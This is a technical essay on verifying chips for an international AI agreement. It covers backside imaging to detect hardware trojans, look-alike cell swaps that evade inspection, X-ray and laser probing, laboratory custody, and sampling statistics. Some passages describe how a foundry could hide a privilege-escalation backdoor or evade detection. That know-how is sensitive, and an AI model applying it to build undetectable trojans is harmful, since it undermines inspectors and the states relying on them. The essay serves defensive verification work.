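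Where the layout shows filler, the software looked for the bright dots that metal plugs make in the image, because these suggest a logic cell. Where the layout shows a logic cell, the software compared its image with that of another cell of the same name on the same chip, and raised an alarm if the two differed too much. Some types of cell look too similar for this to work, so for those it also compared the positions of the dots.

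Taking the reference image from the suspect chip is convenient but fails if the plant has altered every copy of a cell in the same way. Two states that have the full polygons of every cell can calculate from the layout where the dots should be. Jain, Zhou and Guin, in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, describe another source of references, extra gates that designers put in the chip's unused space. Inspectors first confirm by electrical tests that these gates work correctly, then use images of them to train the software that checks the rest of the chip.

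Finally, a person looks at every alarm. Dust and debris affected 161 cells in the study, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* says a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. Inspectors should count a hidden cell as unchecked, clean the chip and photograph the spot again. They can do this because the microscope leaves the thinned chip in place.

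### What the blue team found

The four chips contained no trojans. Moos had designed them during doctoral research and had them manufactured, so nobody could add circuits to them. The red team instead made ten changes to each chip's layout file. In four places, the edited file showed filler where the chip had a logic cell, as if a foundry had added the cell. In the other six, it showed a different logic cell of the same size.

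Changing the file instead of the chip makes little difference to a test of the comparison. But it leaves out the other changes a real foundry would make around a new cell, such as to the wires leading to it, and these might make a real trojan easier to find. On the other hand, the red team chose its positions at random, while an attacker would look for the swaps that are hardest to see.

| Process | Area photographed | Microscope time | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms |
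|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were swapped cells on the 28 nm chip. Ruhr University Bochum reports about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells examined. In its slides, the team counts 3.4 million cells on the four chips, probably because that total includes filler. The number of alarms is manageable, since an inspector who spent a minute on each of the 360 from the 28 nm chip would finish in six hours.

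The result for added cells is more encouraging. A trojan like A2 needs new gates where the layout has filler, and the team found all 16 added cells with only 21 false alarms.

However, pictures of this kind show the cells but not the wires above them. If a foundry cut a wire to an alarm, or joined two wires in an upper layer, the cells would still match the layout. Vashistha and colleagues add that trojans that only make a chip wear out early leave no trace in the transistor layer.

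To check the wiring, inspectors have to strip the chip from the front and photograph each layer before removing it. This is difficult because each layer mixes metal with insulating material, and a treatment that removes one may damage the other. Vashistha and colleagues say that a laboratory may destroy tens of chips before it finds a process that works. An order of a million verification chips could easily supply that many, but EDFA (2026), a magazine for engineers who investigate failed chips, describes delayering several dies as very time-consuming.

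Those engineers often use an ion beam instead, shaving off one thin slice at a time and photographing each new surface. The area is usually no larger than 15 by 15 micrometres, so covering a chip of 25 square millimetres would take more than 110,000 such areas. Inspectors could use the method to follow up an alarm but not to search a whole chip. They would also have to study the results largely by eye. The same issue of EDFA reports five attempts to compare such three-dimensional pictures with the design automatically, some using neural networks. None reliably identified defects without extensive data preparation or manual searching.

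### Cells that look the same

The blue team's three misses might have been due to poor pictures of the 28 nm chip, in which case a better microscope would help, or to cells that look too similar. In March 2026, Dorschel and colleagues published a study of the same pictures that tried to distinguish between these explanations.

They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its metal plugs, called vias. A single picture may miss a via or show a false one, so they aligned pictures of up to 50 copies of each type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. Random errors rarely recur in the same place, so the result depends much less on the quality of any one picture. They checked the results by eye and corrected fewer than 10% of them.

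The team then laid pairs of cells over each other. A via counted as matched if the other cell had one within half the smallest feature spacing of the process. The similarity score is

S = matched vias / all vias in the two cells

Scores range from 0, for patterns with nothing in common, to 1, for identical patterns. Two versions of an OR gate, for example, match in 12 of 16 vias and score 0.75. The team compared only cells of equal width, because others would not fit in the same gap. It also excluded pairs with the same function, because an attacker gains little by swapping them.

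The mean score was 0.35 at 90 nm, 0.373 at 65 nm and 0.37 at 40 nm, but 0.5 at 28 nm. The 28 nm cells themselves are more alike, so a better microscope would solve only part of the problem. Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue in more advanced processes, because tighter packing makes cells more regular. That is plausible, but they studied only one library per process, and the three older libraries show no clear trend.

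The most similar pairs matter more to an attacker than the average. In the 28 nm library, five pairs of different cells scored 1, meaning they were identical by this measure. Four consist of an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input unchanged. The fifth consists of an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they agree. The 90 nm library has one identical pair, also XOR and XNOR. The 40 nm library also has one, made up of a cell that always outputs 1 and another that always outputs 0. The closest pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.97.

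The two cells in each identical pair give opposite outputs. This helps an attacker, who often needs to reverse only a single signal.

Dorschel and colleagues say that imaging these pairs from the front would not help much, because the contacts are in the same places and the lowest metal layer differs little or not at all.

The via positions also improve the search for ordinary swaps. The original software checked whether a cell looked unlike its own type. Dorschel and colleagues check whether some other type fits it better. This test is more robust because a false dot lowers the fit with every type. Their method found all 24 swapped cells in the original challenge, including the three the blue team had missed. False alarms among these cells fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because bright flaws in the pictures looked like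 vias. The team suggests using the old and new methods together, since they tend to fail on different pictures.

### Two or three swaps in a processor

The backdoor that Dorschel and colleagues designed for the Ibex processor replaces a few cells with look-alikes. Their 65 nm layout contains three swaps between XNOR and XOR gates, and their 28 nm layout contains two swaps between inverters and buffers. The wires stay where they are because the exchanged cells connect to them at the same points. In both layouts, the circuit that checks whether a program may perform a privileged operation always allows it. Any program can then read protected memory, which in a verification chip might hold the signing key.

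The team didn't manufacture either processor. They checked the layouts against the manufacturing rules and simulated the circuits with realistic delays. The public dataset contained pictures of nearly all the cells involved, so the team could tell what a microscope would have shown. This is good evidence that an inspector relying on such pictures would miss the 28 nm swaps. The evidence for the 65 nm version is a little weaker because no pair in that library is a perfect match.

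An electrical test would have a better chance of catching this backdoor. Because the backdoor has no trigger, a tester could run an unprivileged program that tries to read protected memory and see that the read succeeds. Hiding the backdoor behind a rare trigger would take many more swaps, and the attacker would have to find a suitable look-alike for each one.

### Leaving look-alikes out of the design

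To remedy this, Dorschel and colleagues told their design software not to use any of the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs at 28 nm. The software built the same processor from other cells. This increased the area by only 0.013% and the power consumption by 0.022%, and worsened the timing by 0.047%.

The foundry still has the banned cells in its library, but it can no longer substitute one for any cell in the design unnoticed. If it replaced an approved cell with a banned inverter, the vias would not match the layout.

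A company that buys chips may have to accept the foundry's library as it is, but two states that have the polygons of every cell can calculate the similarity scores from the files and check each other's results. They need to do this only once per library. Neither state has much reason to refuse a ban on a few cells, because it reveals no secrets and favours neither side. They could also exclude pairs that score slightly below 1. Inspectors could then use faster, less perfect pictures, but the software would have fewer cells to choose from.

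Better still, the states could commission a library in which no two cells share a via pattern. Dorschel and colleagues ask library makers to adopt this as a minimum rule. For a simple chip on an old process, redrawing a few cells should not take much work.

The ban does not stop a state-run foundry from designing its own cell with the same via pattern as an approved one but a different function. The new cell would have to differ in some other way, perhaps in the polysilicon or the lowest metal. Inspectors might catch the difference by comparing every mask with the approved data or by stripping a few chips from the front. If the cells differed only in their doping, inspectors who stripped chips would need to make the dopants visible.

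### X-rays through the chip

Imaging a chip's layers with an electron microscope requires stripping them away, which destroys the chip, so the chips that go into service have not been inspected this way. X-rays could in principle be used to inspect those chips, because they pass through the layers and leave them intact.

The sharpest method is ptychography. A narrow X-ray beam steps across the sample in overlapping spots, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each spot. Software then works out which structure would produce all of the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture. The beam has to be extremely bright and uniform, so most of this work is done at synchrotrons, which are large ring-shaped particle accelerators.

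In *The Naked Chip* (2022), Levi and Aeppli describe how their team developed the method for chips. The team started with a cylinder 10 micrometres wide, cut from a 22 nm Intel processor that had cost about $50. The team's X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres, while a chip may be 10 millimetres across. To image a chip without cutting it, the team tilted it so that the beam took a short path through it, then rotated it in that position. In one test of this technique, called laminography, the team put a small flaw into the design file for the lowest wiring layer. The flaw was obvious when they compared the file with the image.

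The difficulty is that imaging is slow. A square 0.3 millimetres wide took 30 hours to image at a resolution of 500 nanometres, and a region 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours at 19 nanometres. At those rates, a chip of 25 square millimetres would take almost a year at the coarser resolution, which blurs all the fine wiring, and more than a century at the finer one.

Other groups have since improved resolution and speed, though not yet for whole chips. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors. The researchers divided each exposure into short bursts, which let them correct for a slight wobble of the beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which an upgrade of the Swiss synchrotron could in theory cut to one. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography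 at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) still gives 4 nanometres as the team's recent achievement.

*High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (Batey, Rau and Cipiccia, 2022) reports flat images recorded at a British synchrotron at up to 273 square micrometres per second. At that speed, one flat image of a 25-square-millimetre chip would take about 25 hours, but it would show all the layers on top of one another. A three-dimensional picture needs many images from different angles. Imaging a cube 20 micrometres wide this way took just under three hours, so the whole chip would take about 20 years at the same rate.

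Levi and Aeppli, who invented the technique and are optimistic about it, expect brighter synchrotrons and better optics to provide 10,000 times as many usable X-rays one day, allowing a square centimetre to be scanned at 250 nanometres in under 30 hours. Recent experiments still cover small areas. For *BeST* (2026), published in November, researchers at the German synchrotron PETRA III scanned one region of a 40 nm microcontroller with a grid of 46 by 46 beam positions. They first opened the package and thinned the chip from the back, so this procedure could not be used to check a chip before it goes into service.

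It is also unclear how well a chip would work after being scanned. Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2025) say in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that X-rays can image fully intact dies, and they treat imaging a running chip as a future possibility. But Levi and Aeppli mention that too much exposure can deform the chip. Radiation can also change the electrical properties of transistors, so inspectors would have to retest a scanned chip and perhaps watch how it aged.

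Smaller X-ray machines produce less sharp images than synchrotrons but are easier to obtain. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) calls synchrotrons impractical for many uses, since chip plants need results within about a day, and notes that commercial laboratory machines typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. The study's instrument could image features of 160 nanometres. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) reconstructed part of a chip from a 130 nm process without cutting the part out, although they had to deposit a layer of platinum on the chip to generate the X-rays.

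These machines could become useful for a verification chip on a 180 nm process, where most features are larger than 160 nanometres. They would show cut, added or moved wires, which pictures from the back miss. They would probably not show a wrong dopant, because dopants make up a tiny share of the silicon.

### Infrared light and laser probing

Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera behind the chip can image the transistors and the lowest wiring. This requires no vacuum or accelerator and leaves the chip working. But the light has a wavelength of about a micrometre, which blurs anything much smaller. Vashistha and colleagues cite an earlier team that used infrared images to detect replaced or rerouted cells, but they say the method would miss small changes in the transistor layer.

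An infrared picture could still show that a large block is missing or that a die is the wrong design. Designers can make the picture more informative by adding marks that show up in infrared light. Dorschel and colleagues mention two such proposals. One uses tiny metal structures to give each type of cell its own optical signature, and the other adds optical features to the filler cells. If the plant removed marked filler to make room for a trojan, the mark would disappear. The plant could try to build the trojan around the marks or imitate them, so the marks would have to fill most of the spare space.

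Inspectors can use laser probing to observe a chip while it runs. An infrared laser shines through the back of the chip, and the reflected light flickers at the rate the circuit underneath switches. An operator can select one frequency and map everything that switches at that rate. Jain and colleagues describe how Stern and colleagues used this method to find trojans with extra flip-flops, such as those in a trigger's counter.

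The operator makes two maps. For the first, the chip runs normally, and every flip-flop shows up at the clock frequency. For the second, the chip is in test mode, and a tester feeds alternating 1s and 0s through the chains of approved flip-flops. Only flip-flops in the chains follow that pattern, so any that appear on the first map but not the second are suspect. The operator doesn't need to know what the chip does, and the chip still works afterwards.

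A plant could connect the trojan's flip-flops to a chain to make them appear on both maps. The chain would be longer than in the design, and a tester could detect that by counting the clock ticks a bit takes to come out. Cutting the trojan's clock or power until it is needed seems a better evasion, because a flip-flop that never switches does not appear on the first map either. The method also can't find a trigger that has no flip-flops, such as the one in A2, which stores its count in a capacitor. Jain and colleagues conclude that there are still no efficient and accurate ways to detect trojans like A2 or trojans made only of simple gates.

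Of these methods, only infrared imaging and laser probing could soon be used to check chips before they go into service. Both work best on chips made with old processes that have large cells. Inspectors would have to examine the die before packaging, or choose a package that leaves its back accessible. They would also have to do any laser probing before anyone disables the test mode.

### Time, cost and the ownership of the laboratory

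At the blue team's rates, photographing a 25-square-millimetre chip from the back would take about 17 days of microscope time at 90 nm, 13 at 65 nm, 52 at 40 nm and 39 at 28 nm. The times don't rise steadily as the features shrink, which suggests that the settings and equipment matter as much as feature size. With the 91-beam microscope in Jacob and colleagues' patent, preparing the chip would take longer than photographing it.

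The analysis needs much less equipment. In *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a public talk about the blue team's work, Walendy, e7p and Becker say that ordinary computers are sufficient. Dorschel and colleagues used a laptop, which took about 20 hours to find the vias on the 28 nm chip and about three more for the comparisons. Manual review took two to four hours. The same laptop would take about three weeks to find the vias on a 25-square-millimetre chip, but the images are easy to divide among many computers.

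Neither team gives a price per chip. The microscope is the main expense, and *Automated stitching for scanning electron microscopy* (Burian, 2022) names the need for high-quality instruments as a key reason why analysing modern chips is so expensive. Laboratories can rent imaging tools instead of buying them, and a 2022 article in EDFA describes access to rented tools as easy. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* says that synchrotron time is also expensive, but that people consider its cost comparable to that of other methods such as transmission electron microscopy. A state that wants to verify an AI agreement should be able to afford a few microscopes and a trained staff.

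The necessary skills exist outside chip plants. *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions* (Lippmann, Bette and colleagues, 2022) describes a German project, funded by the research ministry, to develop a complete process for analysing chips of 40 nm and below. The partners are the chip maker Infineon, the equipment maker Raith, a university and a research institute. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office took part in the blue team's study.

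The laboratory must not belong to the foundry or its government, because either could photograph a clean chip in place of the sample or copy the image of a clean cell over a suspicious one. A state that has to rely on a rival's foundry should own at least one laboratory, staff it with its own people and bring the samples there under its own guard. It can rent a microscope only if it controls the computer that records the images.

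As with mask inspection, the plant's government would worry that its rival might invent a defect, so its representatives should accompany each chip, watch the thinning and copy the raw image tiles. If the two sides disagree about a cell, they can photograph the same spot again in a third country. Until then, nobody should cut into that spot with an ion beam, because the beam destroys the material it exposes.

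The plant may also object that the pictures reveal trade secrets. Levi and Aeppli found that their X-ray images of chips from several companies were as distinctive as fingerprints and revealed much about how each company made its chips. Competitors have less to learn from images of chips made on an old process.

If the two states use a laboratory in a third country, they can test it the way the red team tested the blue team. Each state changes a few cells in the layout file before the laboratory receives it and keeps a sealed list of the changes. If the laboratory fails to report them, it has not examined the chip properly, and its finding that the rest of the chip is clean is weak evidence. The test works only if the laboratory has never seen the original file, because anyone with both versions could find the changes without looking at the chip.

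## How many chips to test, and how to choose them

Because delayering destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample and have to judge the rest by it. The sample size they need depends mainly on the share of chips the plant altered. One chip is enough if the plant altered all of them, but if it altered only a handful out of a million, no affordable sample is likely to include an altered chip.

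### The chance of missing every altered chip

Suppose the plant has altered D of the N chips in a batch, and inspectors draw n at random. The first chip they draw is clean with a probability of (N − D) / N. That leaves N − 1 chips, of which N − D − 1 are clean, so the second is also clean with a probability of (N − D − 1) / (N − 1), and so on. Multiplying n of these fractions gives the hypergeometric formula, the exact chance that the sample contains no altered chip:

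P(miss) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If the sample is a small part of the batch, removing a few chips hardly changes the proportions. Every fraction is then close to 1 − f, where f = D / N is the altered share, and

P(miss) ≈ (1 − f)^n

The approximation slightly overstates the chance of a miss, so it errs on the safe side. It also doesn't depend on the size of the batch, so a sample of the same size gives nearly the same assurance about 60,000 chips as about a million.

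A microscope can also overlook a trojan. If the test recognises an altered chip with probability p, each chip drawn exposes the plant with probability pf, and the formula becomes

P(miss) ≈ (1 − pf)^n

A 95% chance of catching the tampering requires P(miss) to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − pf), which is roughly 3 / (pf) when pf is small.

| Share of chips altered | Sample if the test never misses | Sample if p = 0.9 | Sample if p = 0.5 |
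|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 29 | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 332 | 598 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 1,663 | 2,995 |

The 95% is the chance of catching a plant that has altered that share of the chips. It doesn't mean that a batch that passes is 95% likely to be clean, because the chance of a clean batch also depends on how likely the plant was to cheat.

### Why 37 out of 40 is not p

The blue team's score of 37 out of 40, or 92.5%, can't be used as p in the formula, because it is a rate per change and p is a rate per chip. A trojan that needs several changed cells gives inspectors several chances to notice it. The score also averages over four processes, although all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. The team found all 30 changes on the other chips, but a team that finds only 90.5% of changes in the long run would still do that about one time in twenty. A plant would also choose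 changes that are harder to find than the red team's random ones.

The formula also requires misses on different chips to be independent. They are not if the plant makes the same invisible change on every tampered chip. If a trojan consists only of swaps between the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found, p is zero for pictures taken from the back, and photographing 3,000 chips instead of 300 would not help.

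Inspectors should therefore use more than one method. In nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sometimes divides a sample among two or three methods and takes only a small number of the most precise measurements. Chip inspectors could photograph most of their sample from the back, strip a few chips from the front to check the wiring, and examine the dopants in a few more. The thorough tests would catch a change the plant made to every chip, but probably not one it made to only 1% of them.

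### How many altered chips would matter

The table leaves open which row to use. The IAEA settles this by working backwards from the harm. It takes the amount of nuclear material that would matter, calculates how many containers someone would have to tamper with to divert that much, and sets the sample size accordingly. As Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain, the agency measures performance by the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough of them to yield a significant quantity. Its formula is

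n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the accepted chance of a miss and D is the smallest number of defective items that would matter.

For chips, D depends on the design. If all verification chips shared one signing key, a single altered chip that leaked it would be enough to forge every record, and inspectors would have to destroy 95% of the order for a 95% chance of finding that chip. If each chip generates its own key, a leak compromises only that chip. A state hiding the work of 10,000 AI chips, each with its own verification chip, would then need to alter about 10,000 verification chips. In an order of a million, that is 1%, and testing 299 chips would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one. For 50 altered chips in a million, the formula gives a sample of about 58,000, which is more than any laboratory could examine, but the state could hide only the small amount of work that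 50 AI chips can do.

Inspectors could also accept a detection probability below 95%. The IAEA usually uses 20, 50 or 90%. If 1% of the chips were altered, inspectors would need to test 23, 69 or 230 chips to reach those levels. Even with a 20% chance of detection per batch, a plant that altered 1% of the chips in each of 16 batches would escape detection less than 3% of the time.

### Sampling by wafer and position

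Inspectors who pick chips at random make no use of their knowledge that an altered mask changes chips in a regular pattern. A batch of 25 wafers, with 125 exposure fields per wafer and 20 copies of a 25-square-millimetre chip per field, has 2,500 chips per wafer and 62,500 in total. If the plant prints one wafer with a mask that has one altered position, it alters one chip in each field, or 125 chips, which is 1 in 500 of the batch. Inspectors would need to pick about 1,500 chips at random to have a 95% chance of including an altered one.

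Inspectors can test fewer chips by dividing the batch into 500 groups, one for each combination of wafer and position, and testing one chip from each group. The 125 altered chips make up one whole group, so the sample is certain to include one of them. This takes a third as many chips as the random sample because inspectors never draw from the same group twice.

A much smaller sample is enough to detect the simpler patterns. Inspectors can take one chip from each of the 25 wafers, varying the position so that all 20 positions appear at least once. This sample is certain to include an altered chip if the plant has altered the same position on every wafer or every chip on one wafer.

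The table below assumes a test that never misses a tampered chip. The single-beam times use the blue team's rate at 90 nm, about 17 days per chip. The last column uses the rate in Jacob and colleagues' patent for a microscope with 91 beams, about 46 minutes per chip. Neither rate includes the time to prepare the chips.

| Sample from one batch | One position altered on every wafer | One wafer altered completely | One position altered on one wafer | Time with one ordinary microscope | Time with one 91-beam microscope |
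|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 chips, covering every wafer and every position | Certain to include one | Certain | 5% | 14 months | 19 hours |
| 500 chips, one per wafer and position | Certain | Certain | Certain | 23 years | 16 days |
| 1,497 chips at random | Practically certain | Practically certain | 95% | 70 years | 48 days |

Time limits the sample more than the supply of chips does, since 500 chips are only 0.8% of the batch. With ordinary microscopes, only the 25-chip plan is realistic, and even that would keep ten machines busy for six weeks per batch. The faster machine makes the 500-chip plan possible, although preparing the chips would then take most of the effort. People also have to check the alarms. At the blue team's 65 nm rate, a chip of this size would produce about 80 false alarms, so 500 chips would give one inspector about four months of work at a minute per alarm.

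These times cover only imaging the cells. To check the wiring faster, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests stripping a separate copy of the chip down to each layer and scanning all the copies at once. This works well if the copies are alike. If the plant has altered only some of them, inspectors can see a change to a single layer only in the chips they stripped to that layer, so every layer needs its own full sample. With 500 chips for each of 30 layers, inspectors would need 15,000 chips, almost a quarter of the batch.

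Sampling by position also loses its advantage if the altered chips follow no pattern. An electron-beam writer could scatter 125 altered chips across the batch, and the 500-chip plan would then have only a 63% chance of including one.

### How control of the masks helps

The plant can alter a single position on a single wafer only if it can bring in another mask or draw on the wafer without one. If inspectors are confident that the same masks printed all 16 batches, any error in a mask must appear at the same position in every field on every wafer. Twenty chips, one from each position, then represent the whole order of a million. If inspectors have also compared the 20 positions on each mask with each other and found no difference, testing one chip would be enough.

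Going that far would be unwise, because the sample also tests whether the control of the masks worked. A sensible compromise is to use the 25-chip plan for each of the 16 batches, or 400 chips in total, which one 91-beam microscope could photograph in about 13 days. If inspectors choose the positions and fields at random, they would also have a 98% chance of picking at least one altered chip when the plant has scattered alterations across 1% of the order. They would have only a 5% chance of exposing a false mask that the plant used once, for one position on one wafer, so control of the masks has to prevent that case.

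A small sample can also represent a large batch when wear, rather than a mask, affects every chip. *Detection of Fraudulently Recycled Integrated Circuits* (Dimopoulos, 2025) proposes a built-in wear sensor for spotting used chips sold as new. In simulations, a random sample of 130 chips was enough to identify a recycled batch with a 1% risk of a false alarm. Every chip in such a batch is worn, so any sample will contain worn chips, and inspectors need 130 only because the chips vary.

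### Drawing the sample

Inspectors should draw the sample from the finished wafers, after the plant has listed them, so that the plant can't keep the chosen chips clean and alter the others. The draw also has to be unpredictable. Taking chips at a fixed interval, a common alternative to random sampling, suits wafers badly. If the list runs through the 20 positions of each field in order, taking every fifth chip samples the same four positions in every field and misses the other 16.

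The two states can choose chips at random without trusting each other's random numbers. Each picks a long secret number and hands over its hash. Once each has the other's hash, they reveal the numbers, check them against the hashes and add them. The sum determines which chips to take. Neither state can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. A state could still refuse to reveal its number after seeing that the result would go against it, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

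### What nuclear inspectors do with equipment they cannot trust

Arms control has a similar problem with radiation detectors. An inspector confirming that a container holds a warhead needs a detector that gives true readings, but the host country will not let the inspector take the detector away after it has measured a secret object. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes a way around this. The host presents several identical detectors, and the inspectors randomly pick one for the measurement and another to take home and fully disassemble.

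If the host has rigged one of three copies, the inspectors are equally likely to use it and be deceived, take it home and discover the fraud, or leave it on the shelf. If the host rigs all three, it is certain to deceive them at first, but they are also certain to discover the fraud if their examination at home is good enough.

MacArthur and colleagues warn that people often treat random selection as a cure-all. It gives inspectors more time and better access to examine a copy, but they must make sure nobody changes either copy after the draw. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron later add joint design beforehand and a joint seal on the spare copies in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012). They concede that the practicalities are not well understood and that the method can become cumbersome and expensive.

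Treaties have used parts of this idea. New START, a US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, has an *Annex on Inspection Activities* that covers cases where the inspected country supplies the detectors. The country first provides one item of each model for purchase or examination. It then stores one to three sets where the inspectors enter the country, in containers under the inspectors' seals, and the inspectors choose which to use. The annex does not require them to choose at random. The inspected country also picks the item to be examined, so it could provide one it had not tampered with. Chip inspectors should insist on choosing both the chips they destroy and the chips that go into service.

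The earlier START treaty had a rule for broken seals. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* let inspectors use an extra set they had brought if they found that someone had tampered with every container. An agreement on chips needs a similar rule, such as requiring the plant to replace any wafer whose seal is broken.

### Custody after the draw

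A clean sample is evidence about the remaining chips only if nobody swaps them. The laboratory may need weeks or months to test the sample, and during that time the rest of the batch should stay on uncut wafers sealed by both states. MacArthur and colleagues point out that small items are harder to keep track of, and a few hundred wafers are much easier to guard than a million loose chips.

The states should also set aside some chips from the same wafers and positions as the sample. If the laboratory reports a trojan that came from a mask, the reserved chips should contain it too, and a laboratory in a third country can check them. If the reserved chips don't contain the trojan, the foundry may have edited that one chip, or someone may have planted it.

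Packaging breaks the wafer seals, so inspectors need a second sample afterwards. They can choose boxes at random and then chips from each box, as the IAEA does with items in containers. If they spread the sample over enough boxes, about 299 chips would again reveal tampering with 1% or more of the whole order, whether it happened in the plant or on the packaging line. They should take the sample as late as possible, ideally when the chips reach the data centre. For inspections there, Baker suggests that inspectors name chips by their unique identifiers and arrive at random times with little notice, which gives the operator less time to find a substitute.

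### Who gets which chip

The two states should split the remaining chips evenly and at random. If the state that owns the plant could choose, it could send altered chips to its own data centres and clean ones to its rival. With a random split, about half of the altered chips go to the rival, which can take apart as many of its own chips as it likes, for as long as it likes, including those it retires years later. A plant that has altered many chips therefore always risks being caught by a later inspection.

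Drawing lots can also decide which server each chip goes into, and this may matter even more. Suppose a server holds eight AI chips, each with its own verification chip, and secret work requires all eight verification chips to report falsely. A state that could choose where its altered chips go could control 1% of the servers by altering 1% of the verification chips. If the chips are placed at random and a fraction f of them are altered, the probability that all eight in a server are altered is f^8, so the state would have to alter 56% of them to control 1% of the servers. Inspectors would then need to take apart 4 chips instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

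Assigning chips to servers by lot works only if the chips stay where they were assigned. If the operator can move them between servers, it can gather the altered ones in one place, so inspectors have to seal each chip into its server and check some of the seals later. Random assignment also doesn't help if a few altered chips working separately are enough for the state's purpose.
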